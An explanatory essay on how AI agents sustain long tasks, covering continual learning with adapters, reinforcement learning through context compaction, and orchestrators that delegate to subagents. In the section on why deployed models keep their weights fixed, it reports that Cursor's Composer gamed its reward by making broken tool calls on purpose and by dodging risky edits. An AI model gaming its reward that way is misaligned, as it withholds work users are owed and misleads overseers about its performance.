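An adapter stays the same size no matter how much work it has learned from. For Llama 3.1 405B, a rank-32 adapter on the four attention matrices of every layer would take about 0.8 GB, as much as the KV cache for 1,568 tokens. An adapter saves much less memory with designs such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose cache is several hundred times smaller per token.

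Mirtaheri and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 109 tasks in four settings. Tasks within a setting shared features such as a code repository or a database. They counted only the first 16 attempts at each task, before the agent had learned anything from that task, so the scores measure what carried over from earlier tasks. For comparison, they kept earlier successful attempts in the context word for word, up to a token limit.

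| Setting | No learning | Adapter only | Context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs to one code repository | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| File tasks in a suite of apps | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Measurements in a simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Repairs to queries on one database | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

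Most of the gain came from the context. The adapter added 2.2 points, barely more than the noise in the averages, though it helped on average under all four ways of choosing what to keep in the context, by as much as 6.3 points.

Agents with old attempts in their context stopped looking up things they already knew, which saved time, but they also stopped checking their work. On one task, the agent had to split an electricity bill among roommates. With context alone, it did this correctly in 10 of 16 attempts and checked the payment requests after making them in only one. In one attempt, it read a bill of $119, found three roommates and asked each for $31.25, although a quarter of $119 is $29.75. With the adapter as well, it was correct in all 16 attempts and checked the requests in seven. The facts came from the context and the habit of checking came from the weights, roughly as one would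 expect.

The experiment probably favours context, because a stream of 22 tasks is short and its useful parts fit in a window. On the database, which had 44 tasks, the adapter did as well as the context. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite an opposite result from *CLaaS* (2026), in which weight updates beat context on a test of following instructions. The *CLaaS* system retrains a deployed agent from its own work. It learns from single attempts and reuses old ones from a buffer, which is closer to real work, since few jobs offer 16 tries at the same task.

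### Why deployed models keep their weights fixed

The oldest obstacle is forgetting. A network stores everything in the same weights, so training on something new can overwrite something old, a problem researchers described in 1989 and now call catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* cites some evidence that it gets worse in larger language models. Developers limit it by mixing old training data with the new, or by using an adapter, which they can remove to get the original model back. But an adapter can still do harm while it is switched on. *Latent Context Compilation* (2026) reports that training a document into a model often damages its general ability to follow instructions. Mirtaheri and colleagues also tried a different update rule, in which the agent imitates a copy of itself that has seen a successful attempt or the grader's feedback. With that rule alone, success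 on the app tasks fell from 57.7% to 44.8%.

Google researchers are trying to redesign models so that they can learn without forgetting. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a network in which some parts change quickly and others slowly, so that new information needn't disturb old knowledge. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) adds a "wake" phase, in which the model picks up temporary information, and a "sleep" phase, in which it consolidates that information without new input. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told *Transformer* that Nested Learning probably just makes a model forget a little less. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is far more confident, and in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* he calls forgetting "totally curable" with an algorithm he helped develop.

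A model that learns the wrong thing may be harder to fix than one that forgets, because it retains the mistake. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) gives a public example. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, retrains its model Composer on users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. At first the company discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail, because those failures then went unpenalized. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

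Cursor fixed both problems by changing the reward. It noticed the second because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code. If a model learned from only one project, its developer would have far less data in which to notice such a drift. Nobody can delete a bad habit from the weights the way they could delete a false line from a notes file. The developer can restore last week's adapter, but the model then loses everything useful it has learned since.

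Giving each instance its own weights also makes serving more expensive. One copy of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 810 GB, and thousands of instances can share it. If each had its own full copy, a thousand would need 810 TB. Giving each a 0.8 GB adapter instead would add about 800 GB to the shared copy, which is affordable but roughly doubles the memory for weights. An update also makes the instance's KV cache out of date, because the old weights produced it. Reprocessing the agent's whole history would then cost the full input price, as it does when a cache expires. It therefore makes sense to update at a compaction or a fresh start, when the agent has to rebuild most of its cache anyway.

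An updated model also has to be checked. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that continual learning is limited by the loss of certification rather than by computing time, since every benchmark report, security review and outside sign-off applies to one particular set of weights. At Davos in 2026 the computer scientist Yejin Choi made the same point about safety tests, according to Transformer. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue further that a test at release can't capture how a system behaves as it continues to learn. Cursor runs its test suites on each new version before release, which is workable for one shared model updated several times a day but would be much harder for ten thousand customers, each with a separate, diverging adapter.

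### Whether models need it

In a 2025 essay, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to edit transcripts and pick clips, and rated them five out of ten. He found that impressive, but the models stayed at five while his human editors kept improving. He also complained that Claude Code would undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because compaction had removed the reason for it. If AI progress stopped that day, he wrote, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work.

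Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people probably learn on the job by something like reinforcement learning, noticing when something goes well or badly and adjusting. On this view, AI systems are worse only in degree, because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example. Greenblatt added that other problems, such as confusion or poor skill as agents, were holding models back on most useful tasks. Another reply, by one of the people behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds of AI learning on the job by the end of 2028 and expected a clumsy version first, with weekly and then daily training runs on real work. Cursor's five-hour cycle is already more frequent than daily, although it trains one model on everybody's work and doesn't make an agent familiar with a single project.

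Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the most prominent holder of the opposing view. When Patel interviewed him in February 2026, Amodei said that training plus a million tokens of context, which he compared to days or weeks of human reading, might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He said Anthropic's programmers rarely complained that Claude hadn't worked at the company for a year. Patel answered that code is a special case, because the codebase is itself a written memory. Amodei took this as support for his side, because he thought the model had got from its context what a new employee needs six months to learn.

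Both are right about code, but they disagree about how many other jobs have their knowledge written down. A video editor's sense of what a particular audience likes mostly isn't written down. Amodei thought a model could work much of it out from old interviews, past edits and conversations with staff. He also said there was a good chance researchers would solve continual learning within a year or two, and he described longer contexts as an engineering problem. Ten months later, the leading models' windows are still about a million tokens.

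Patel's view of training models in advance has softened a little. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that companies wouldn't need to train models on web browsers and Excel in advance if the models were close to human-like learners. That same month, he predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that some lab would release something called continual learning in 2026, with human-level learning perhaps five to ten years further off. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, he estimated that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. But he now accepted that this inefficiency can be worthwhile for common tasks, because a company trains the skill once and uses it in billions of sessions, and he limited his doubt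 to work that nobody could have trained a model for in advance.

Events in 2026 have supported the view that models would keep learning mainly through notes and retraining. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" that year, but on 27 October Google Research's *The sleep framework* described deployed models as largely static. The memory features that OpenAI and Anthropic released, Codex's notes and Claude's dreaming, change text, not weights, and agents using such tools now work for days. *Prosaic Continual Learning* had forecast much of this, on the grounds that models would get better at writing notes as they got better at everything else.

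However, much of the evidence that agents gain from improving their own notes and tools comes from single, unchanging domains, according to *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026). Some investors are betting that stored text won't be enough. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* reports that the startup Engram wants to train a team's knowledge into a model so that it has a long-serving employee's knowledge of the company. No public result yet shows a frontier model gaining more over months from such training than from a well-kept set of files.

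## Training models by reinforcement learning to work over long horizons

Updating a model's weights during a job teaches it about that job. Developers can also train a model before release to be better at long jobs in general, for example to keep trying after a failure, test its repairs and write notes it can use in its next context window. They mostly do this by reinforcement learning on tasks whose result a program or another model can check.

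### Rollouts, rewards and updates

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task during training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained a coding model that it built on the open model Kimi K2.5. The training system picks a task, such as a bug in a large code base, and the model produces a group of separate rollouts in which it reads files, edits code and runs commands. Each rollout gets a reward based on whether the code is correct, concise and well engineered. An update then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the better rollouts, using a rule like the one Mirtaheri and colleagues used on their adapters. Cursor applies the rule to all of the model's weights and never trains on the same task twice.

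Composer 2's average score and its best score out of several attempts both rose throughout reinforcement learning. This suggests that the model became more consistent and also learned to solve tasks it would otherwise have failed every time. Some researchers suspect that such training only makes a model more consistent at what it could already do, but in that case the best score should have stayed flat.

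### What goes wrong as rollouts get longer

A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit of information, whether the attempt took 2,000 tokens or two million, so the reward provides less information about each part of a longer attempt.

It is also unclear which steps earned the reward. Suppose an agent is fixing the website that times out because its application has too few database connections. In one attempt, the agent raises the number to 100, crashes the application, notes that the database accepts at most 50, spends an hour on an unrelated part of the program, and finally sets the number to 40. The tests pass, so the update makes all of those steps more likely, including the wasted hour. In another attempt, the agent investigates sensibly but fails because of a typing error, so the update makes the sensible investigation less likely.

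Such accidents average out only over many attempts. Suppose writing down the limit of 50 raises the chance of success from 30% to 40%. A conventional statistical test would need about 350 attempts with the note and 350 without it to detect the difference reliably.

Finally, each attempt takes as long as the task. *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that reproducing a research paper can take an agent more than 12 hours, and describes this as too long for training on complete runs. Running attempts in parallel doesn't shorten any one of them. A modest training run of a hundred updates would last almost two years if each update had to wait for week-long attempts. Developers can keep updating the model while slow attempts are running, but a finished attempt then comes from an outdated version and is a less reliable guide for the current one. Cursor reduces the mismatch by loading new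 weights in the middle of an attempt.

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) adds that a model can overfit to one harness, learning habits that work only with a particular set of tools or way of handling context. KAT-Coder's developers therefore varied the harness during training.

### CompactionRL

If a harness compacts the context during real work, a model should train with compaction too. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method from Tsinghua University, trains the model on its summaries as well as the rest of its work. During a training rollout, compaction works much as it does in the coding agent Pi, but it starts when fewer than 10,240 tokens of the window remain, and only the last two turns stay word for word. Each rollout consists of execution segments, which contain the work between compactions, and summary segments, which contain the summaries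 that the same model writes.

The researchers trained two open models, GLM-4.7-Flash with a context window of 64,000 tokens and GLM-4.5-Air with 80,000. They allowed up to three compactions per rollout, so a rollout could cover up to four windows of work, with up to four execution segments and three summary segments.

All the segments share the reward for the final result, because the summary affects that result as much as the work does. Li and colleagues tested this by having GLM-4.7-Flash attempt 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, while they changed only the model that wrote the summaries. It solved 49.0% of the tasks with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50.5% with its own and 55.5% with those by Qwen3.5-27B, a difference of 13 tasks between the worst and best summarisers. The researchers chose not to score the summaries separately, because a hand-written checklist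 might reward details that turn out not to matter.

CompactionRL averages over all the tokens the model wrote, so that each counts equally. Summaries are much shorter than execution segments, so if training averaged over segments, each token in a 1,000-token summary would carry 30 times the weight of a token in a 30,000-token execution segment. A rollout with more compactions would also count for more than one with fewer. CompactionRL also gives each token its own advantage, whereas Mirtaheri and colleagues gave every token in an attempt the same one.

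To get an advantage for each token, CompactionRL trains a second network, the critic, which reads the context at any point and estimates the reward the run will end with. Call its estimate V(x). The surprise at token t is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ)

where rₜ is the reward at that point, zero until the end, and γ discounts later rewards. If the critic's estimate jumps from 0.3 to 0.6 when the agent measures that each request holds a connection for 9 seconds, the surprise is 0.3, and it counts in favour of the steps that led to the measurement. A token's advantage adds up the surprises that follow it, each fading with distance:

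Aₜ = Σₗ (γλ)ˡ δₜ₊ₗ

With λ close to 1, surprises that come long after a token still count almost fully. A lower λ makes the model learn mostly from what happened soon after each token.

Compaction upsets this calculation. To save time, the training system processes the segments separately and places the final reward at the end of each one. A step taken before the first compaction then appears to come just before success, even if the agent still had hours of work ahead. CompactionRL corrects for this by multiplying every advantage in a segment by

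(γλ)ᴺ

where N is the number of tokens the model generated in later segments. Li and colleagues set γ to 1 and λ to 1 − 1/(1.5 × the response length). For a response of 30,000 tokens, λ is 1 − 1/45,000. If the model wrote 20,000 tokens after the segment, the factor is (1 − 1/45,000)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.64, so the early steps keep 64% of the credit they would otherwise get.

The correction is approximate because it scales down each segment's own estimate without passing back what the critic learned later. Much longer runs could also be a problem. With the same λ and 200,000 later tokens, the factor would be about 0.01, so the outcome would have almost no effect on the training of early decisions. Tying λ to the response length reduces this problem by moving λ closer to 1 as responses grow.

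The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over three test runs, with compaction switched on in every test.

| Training | Flash, SWE-bench Verified | Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Air, SWE-bench Verified | Air, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 50.5% | 13.5% | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 48.2% | 12.4% | 62.5% | 23.6% |
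| With compaction, but no learning from summary tokens | 54.5% | 12.4% | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| CompactionRL | 56.0% | 20.2% | 66.4% | 26.2% |

CompactionRL beat the starting model by 5.5 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6.7 on Terminal-Bench for GLM-4.7-Flash, and by 6.6 and 4.9 points for GLM-4.5-Air. Some of Air's gain would have come from any reinforcement learning, since ordinary training without compaction added 2.7 and 2.3 points. For Flash, ordinary training made performance with compaction worse. On SWE-bench Verified, most of the improvement came from training with compacted contexts, even without training the model's summaries. On Terminal-Bench, training with compacted contexts didn't help by itself, and the whole gain depended on training the summaries. That gain was only about four to six tasks out of 89.

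Removing either technical fix lowered Air's score on SWE-bench Verified by several points. The score fell to 60.0%, about where it started, without token-level averaging, and to 63.0% without the (γλ)ᴺ correction.

As training went on, the model wrote longer and more detailed summaries, while the version that didn't learn from summary tokens wrote shorter ones. Claude Opus 5, acting as a judge, rated the trained summaries 3.52 out of 5, against 3.30 for a model trained without compaction. Scores for recording the task's requirements improved by 0.33 points, but scores for recording failed attempts and rejected ideas improved by only 0.10. Rejected ideas often make no difference to the result, so rewarding the result gives the model little incentive to write them down.

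These experiments provide little evidence about very long runs, because most tasks in them needed few compactions. When Li and colleagues limited the trained Air model to one compaction, it scored 65.3% on SWE-bench Verified, only a point less than with three. More encouragingly, CompactionRL with 80,000-token windows beat an Air model trained and tested with a single 160,000-token window, which scored 64.0%. However, CompactionRL could use up to twice as many tokens in total. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, has since used the method to train the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.2.

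### A more direct signal for summaries

CompactionRL is one of several attempts to train models through compaction. *ReSum* (2025) trained search agents on rollouts split into segments by summaries, but it didn't train the summariser. *Beyond the Context Window* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents SUPO, which trains the work and the summaries together, as CompactionRL does. SUPO has no critic, so every segment of a rollout gets the same advantage, and the system can't compare a group of attempts until the slowest one finishes. In Li and colleagues' reproduction, SUPO raised GLM-4.5-Air's score by only 2 points on SWE-bench Verified and not at all on Terminal-Bench. However, Li and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and they used different tasks from the searching and tool use for which Lu and colleagues report large gains.

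In all these methods, a summary gets credit only through the final result, perhaps hundreds of steps later. *RECAP*, from November 2026, adds a much earlier signal. It uses REMORY's distance measure to compare the model's predictions after a compaction with those the same model would have made with the old context. The smaller the distance over the tokens the model writes after the compaction, the higher the summary's additional reward. Each token in the later steps also gets a correction, equal to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the old context to its probability under the compacted one.

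Suppose the summary leaves out the crash, and the agent starts to raise the connections to 100 again. It gives the decisive token a probability of 40%, but would have given it 2% with the crash still in its context. The correction is then ln(0.02/0.40), or about −3, which strongly discourages that move. The training system needs only the existing rollout to calculate this.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, with windows of 32,000 tokens. BrowseComp-Plus is a variant of the BrowseComp search test.

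| Training signal | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| Final result and reward for summaries | 56.7% | 47.9% |
| Final result and correction of later steps | 60.3% | 47.1% |
| All three (RECAP) | 62.8% | 51.1% |
| Final result only, one window of 128,000 tokens | 63.8% | 55.5% |

RECAP gained 4.6 and 4.3 points over training on the final result alone. Rewarding summaries did little by itself, so the method works more by teaching the model to write and use summaries together than by teaching it to write better ones. The BrowseComp-Plus result is uncertain, because RECAP's score varied by almost four points between test runs and the test has only 150 questions.

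A model that learns to act as if it still had its old context also learns to preserve the old context's mistakes. If Gemini's history contained the mistaken claim that it needed the Tea, RECAP's extra signal would favour a summary that kept it looking for the Tea. Only the reward for the final result would count against such a summary.

### Practising long work in short stretches

Developers can also train on shorter rollouts and hope that the skill carries over to longer ones. With ordinary reinforcement learning it carries over poorly, and *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains why. If training allows 16,000 tokens, only attempts that finish within that limit can earn a reward, so the model learns to finish by then. If it continues past the limit, it is working from text longer than any it saw in training, and its reasoning often becomes repetitive.

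In Reasoning Cache, the model thinks for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a summary of at most about 2,000, discards the thinking and starts again from the problem and the summary. Each stretch looks like the ones in training, however long the whole process lasts. The model gives an answer at the end of every stretch, and each answer gets its own reward, so there is no need to work out how much an early stretch contributed to a much later success. The training system also stores old summaries and starts new rollouts from them, so the model can practise the late stages of a problem without repeating the early ones.

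A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way scored 40% on a 2025 mathematics competition with 16,000 tokens and nearly 70% with 512,000, 32 times its training length. Wu and colleagues also collected problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 separate attempts. With 256,000 tokens per attempt, the trained model solved nearly 35% of them at least once in 16 attempts, while the untrained model solved 20% using the same procedure. *QED-Nano* (2026) applies the method to writing proofs, with reasoning equivalent to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

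Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems benefits greatly from having an answer to check every 16,000 tokens. An agent that spends its first day reading the code of a payment system may do excellent work without yet producing anything a program could mark as right or wrong.

One way around this is to give partial credit. KLong's developers trained it to reproduce research papers, a task in which a grader can score whatever code exists when time runs out against a list of required parts. They raised the time limit in stages, and its score on PaperBench rose from 55.9 before reinforcement learning to 57.3 with a limit of two hours, 58.7 with four and 62.6 with six. *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) instead chains short problems into longer ones and lengthens the chains as the model improves.

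### Persistence, checking and notes

KLong learned much of its persistence by imitation, before any reinforcement learning. Its developers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce thousands of long runs, cut them into overlapping pieces short enough for the context window, and trained KLong to continue them. KLong's average run grew from 115 turns to 733 and from 1.5 hours to 8.9. Its PaperBench score rose from 38.6 to 55.9, a bigger gain than it made from all the reinforcement learning that followed.

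Persistence is useful only if the model can tell when a task deserves it. Cursor subtracts a penalty for effort from Composer's reward, and designed it so that further effort gets cheaper as a run goes on. If x is the effort so far, counted in tokens, tool calls and turns, one more unit costs

(1 + kx)⁻ᵠ

where k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, a unit of effort costs half as much at x = 3 as at the start, and a tenth as much at x = 99. Composer therefore has a strong reason to be quick with an easy request and little reason to abandon a difficult one after hundreds of steps.

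Models seem to check their earlier reasoning partly because they receive it as a summary. When Wu and colleagues gave an untrained model a summary of its earlier reasoning, it most often verified the summary's claims, and next most often tried a different approach. Rewarding correct results then favours the attempts in which checking caught a mistake.

The best public evidence on notes comes from Cursor, which trains Composer on its own summaries with the same shared reward as CompactionRL. In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush compared this method with a carefully tuned compaction prompt, thousands of tokens long, that listed what to preserve. Composer's prompt contains little more than "Please summarize the conversation". Its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 5,000 for the tuned prompt, and compaction caused half as much error. CompactionRL's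 summaries grew longer with training, so the models seem to learn which details their later steps will need, rather than simply learning to be brief or thorough.

In one test, an early version of Composer got the 1993 game *Doom* running on a simulated processor after 170 turns. It summarized more than 100,000 tokens in about 1,000. The summary listed the errors it had met and how it fixed each one, described what was still broken, and named a memory setting that might be too small. Details like these would have kept the agent in the earlier example from crashing the database again.

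Reinforcement learning can also teach models unintended habits. Composer began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments and to do everything through the command line, and Cursor had to add rewards to discourage unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

### From hours to weeks

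Whether these habits last for weeks depends partly on whether we count the time a person would need or the time the model takes. Epoch AI and METR's MirrorCode benchmark includes a programming task that they estimate would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished it in 14 hours for $251. A model can therefore do some jobs that take people weeks without week-long training runs, although the hardest tasks in the benchmark remained unsolved in July.

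Leading laboratories publish little about how long their training rollouts are. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model trained to work across several context windows by compaction, and reported that it had worked on single tasks for more than 24 hours, fixing failed tests until it succeeded. The announcement doesn't give the length of the training runs, so we can't tell how far these tasks exceeded them. Z.ai claims on its *GLM-5* page that the model's successor, GLM-5.1, keeps improving a solution over thousands of tool calls. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* describes GLM-5.2 as much stronger still on long tasks, but that model also has a new million-token window, so the improvement can't be credited to CompactionRL alone.

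There is a good argument that the skill should carry over to runs much longer than those in training. An agent in its fiftieth context window does much the same thing as one in its third. It reads the notes, decides what to do, does it and writes new notes. If it does this well, the number of windows should not matter. Reasoning Cache supports this argument, as does work by Lu and colleagues, whose search agents improved further when they could summarise more often in tests than they had in training.

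The argument fails when the difficulty changes over time. Salle and colleagues found that summaries lost more of a task's rules with every ten compactions, and a model trained on tasks with at most three compactions has had little training on that problem. Some decisions also cause trouble only later. If an agent picks a quick but awkward database design on Monday, the problem may not appear until two weeks later, when a new feature won't fit. Training on six-hour tasks would reward the quick design.

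There is also little evidence that the skill carries over to other kinds of work. Training on research papers raised KLong's results from 304 to 314 of 500 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, from 7 to 8 of 48 hard Terminal-Bench tasks, and from 15 to 23 of 300 security tasks. All three gains are small. Composer, CompactionRL and RECAP all trained on tasks similar to the ones in their tests.

Habits such as testing, rereading the instructions and recording failures will probably carry over from training to tasks that last weeks, because their benefits appear within hours. Judgement about slow consequences probably won't, unless developers find rewards that arrive as late as the consequences do. Real users could supply some of these rewards. Cursor expects that as agents take on longer background jobs, people will respond less often but will judge a finished result, which is a clearer signal than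 a reaction to a single edit. Such signals will also be scarce, since a machine can complete 84 two-hour rollouts in the time one week-long job takes.

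## Orchestrators that give subagents fresh contexts

Even a well-trained agent fills its context window with everything it reads and tries, including its mistakes. An orchestrator is an instance that divides up a job and starts subagents to do the parts. It keeps most of that text out of its own window because it normally sees only the subagents' final reports.

### The procedure

Suppose an orchestrator is in charge of the website that times out under load, and it needs to know whether the database is to blame. Delegating the question takes four steps:

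1. The orchestrator writes a brief. It asks whether the site runs out of database connections, how many it needs at peak load and how many the database accepts.
2. The harness starts a new instance. Its window holds the brief, some standing instructions and the descriptions of its tools, but nothing from the orchestrator's own history.
3. The subagent reads code and logs, runs tests and follows a few wrong leads, all in its own window.
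4. The subagent writes a short report, and the harness adds it to the orchestrator's window without the rest of the subagent's history.

Anthropic gives typical sizes. A subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens or more, and often returns only 1,000 to 2,000.

Like compaction, this replaces a long history with a short text, but here the brief specifies which question the text must answer. That advantage disappears when the orchestrator later needs something the brief didn't cover. If the brief had asked only whether connections were the cause, the subagent might not have reported the database's limit of 50.

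### What delegation saves

Suppose each part of a job takes 100,000 tokens and ends in a 2,000-token report. An orchestrator with a million-token window would fill it after 10 parts if it did the work itself. If it delegates the parts to subagents, it has room for 500 reports, or 400 if it also writes a 500-token brief for each part.

Splitting the work among subagents doesn't reduce the total. Five hundred parts still take 50 million tokens, and the orchestrator has to read the reports as well. Subagents also repeat one another's reading. If each needs 20,000 tokens to learn how the program is organised, 500 of them use 10 million tokens for that.

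Fresh contexts do reduce rereading, because an agent's whole history goes back in as input at every turn. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) considers an agent that does five independent subtasks in one context, so that the KV cache still holds the first four during the fifth. If each subtask takes 50 turns and each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the single window processes 62.75 million tokens of input, while five fresh windows process 12.75 million in total. At Claude Fable 5.2's cached rate, the input costs about $12.55 with one window and $2.55 with five.

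Some jobs require a lot of reading however the work is divided. If 10 million tokens of notes were split into 20 equal blocks and a subagent checked each pair of blocks for contradictions, the subagents would read 190 million tokens in total, although the orchestrator would see only 190 short reports.

### Saving context and saving time

None of these savings require the subagents to run at the same time. An orchestrator can start one, wait for its report and use what it learned to write a better brief for the next. Running them together saves time, but then no subagent can benefit from what the others find.

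Delegating to one subagent at a time is the natural choice for debugging, where each result changes what to try next. Parallel subagents suit jobs such as looking up the same fact about a hundred companies.

Rahul Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, thinks saving context matters more in long jobs. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a programming session in which an orchestrator started four subagents at once. Three of them took about 12, 5½ and 7 minutes, so running them together took 12 minutes instead of about 25. But two of the four worked on the same part of the program, and each had to learn its architecture and testing conventions separately. Garg now tries to keep together tasks that require the same understanding, and to start no more than two to four subagents at a time. The advice comes from a few sessions with one model, and Garg doesn't present the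 numbers as general.

### The Riemann zeta run

In August 2026 Anthropic described a mathematical result that one of its Claude models had found by coordinating subagents. The result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859 and still unproved when Claude began, is that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line.

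Mathematicians had also worked on the weaker question of what share of the zeros they could prove to be on the line. The best answer was 41.6%, up only 0.8 percentage points in 37 years, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *突发！Claude黎曼猜想最大突破，已被人类数学家验证* (2026). Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* explains that even a share of 100% wouldn't have settled the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros and a vanishingly small share of them could still be exceptions.

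Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. According to Anthropic, Claude tried 650 ideas of its own, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again. This time Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts, made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going". Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

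Anthropic's annotated transcript *How the one-half result was found* (2026) covers one of the subagents, which the orchestrator had briefed to develop a particular idea for limiting the number of zeros off the line. Over 3 hours and 34 minutes and 53 tool calls, the subagent found that the idea led nowhere. It then turned the same mathematical object around and arrived at a bound of one half, by a route the brief hadn't suggested. If the brief had asked only whether the idea worked, the subagent might have reported just that it didn't, which would have been correct but useless.

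The two sessions together used 31 million output tokens. Divided equally among 60 subagents, that would be about 517,000 each. The real average must be lower, because the total includes the first session and everything the orchestrator wrote. A typical subagent therefore wrote too little to fill a million-token window, although its tool results also took up space. The subagents saved time as well as context, since a single instance writing 50 tokens a second would need more than seven days to produce 31 million tokens.

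The orchestrator needed far less in its context. It had to keep track of which approaches had failed and why, which partial results had survived refereeing, and what to try next. The scripts and numerical output could stay in files or in the subagents' windows. Sixty reports of 2,000 tokens each come to 120,000 tokens, about an eighth of a million-token window, and a list of the 650 failed ideas at 100 tokens each would add 65,000.

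Before the result was announced, Claude had subagents review the proofs, look for counterexamples, search 54 downloaded papers for earlier versions of the result, and prove it again from scratch. Two Anthropic mathematicians also derived the result independently, according to the paper, which lists Claude as its author (2026). Claude worked with another employee on a version that the proof checker Lean could verify. In September, the number theorist Youness Lamzouri confirmed the result and gave a shorter, stronger proof, according to 凤凰网.

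The run shows that an orchestrator can keep difficult research on course for a day and a half, through far more text than one context window can hold. It is much weaker evidence that teams beat single agents. Anthropic mentions subagents only for the second attempt, but that attempt also included more encouragement and was another chance to succeed by luck. Nobody gave a single instance with good notes the same number of tokens for comparison.

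Mathematics is also unusually easy to delegate. A subagent can spend hours proving a lemma and report the result in a few lines, and another subagent can check the proof without knowing how it was found. A half-finished repair to a large program is much harder to hand over.

### Cognition and Anthropic on multi-agent systems

In June 2025 Cognition and Anthropic published apparently opposite advice a day apart. Cognition's post, by its co-founder Walden Yan, was titled "Don't Build Multi-Agents". jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), based on a session with Yan, compares splitting a programming task among agents to a game of telephone, in which important information gets lost. Yan's example is a copy of the mobile game *Flappy Bird*. If one subagent builds the background and another builds the bird, each has to make style choices the brief doesn't cover, and the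 two halves may not match. Sending both subagents the full request doesn't solve this, because neither can see the other's choices.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that sends subagents to search the web. This system beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's own research test. One task, finding the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, can easily be split up by company.

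The 90.2% isn't a fair measure of the value of teamwork, because the team also used more tokens. By Anthropic's figures, quoted by Constellation Research, single agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many, so the team used nearly four times as many as a single agent typically would. Anthropic also found that token use explained most of the variation in performance. But extra tokens aren't much use to a single agent if the added text overflows or clutters its window, and subagents gave the system a way to use them.

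The companies disagreed less than the titles suggest. Anthropic warned that its design was a poor fit for tasks that have many dependencies or require all agents to share the same context, and gave most coding as an example. Cognition changed its position ten months later and now describes a narrower class of systems that work, in which "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". Several agents may read, search and advise, but only one changes any given piece of code.

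One such arrangement has a second instance review code written by Cognition's agent Devin. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a summary of Cognition's April 2026 post, reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, and that about 58% of them are severe. The reviewer works better when it starts without the writer's context, which after hours of work is full of instructions, errors and abandoned approaches. It reads only the changes and whatever code it needs to understand them. It also can't pick up a false claim from the writer's history, as Gemini's critic probably did in Pokémon. The writer, which has the user's instructions in its context, then decides which of the reported bugs to fix.

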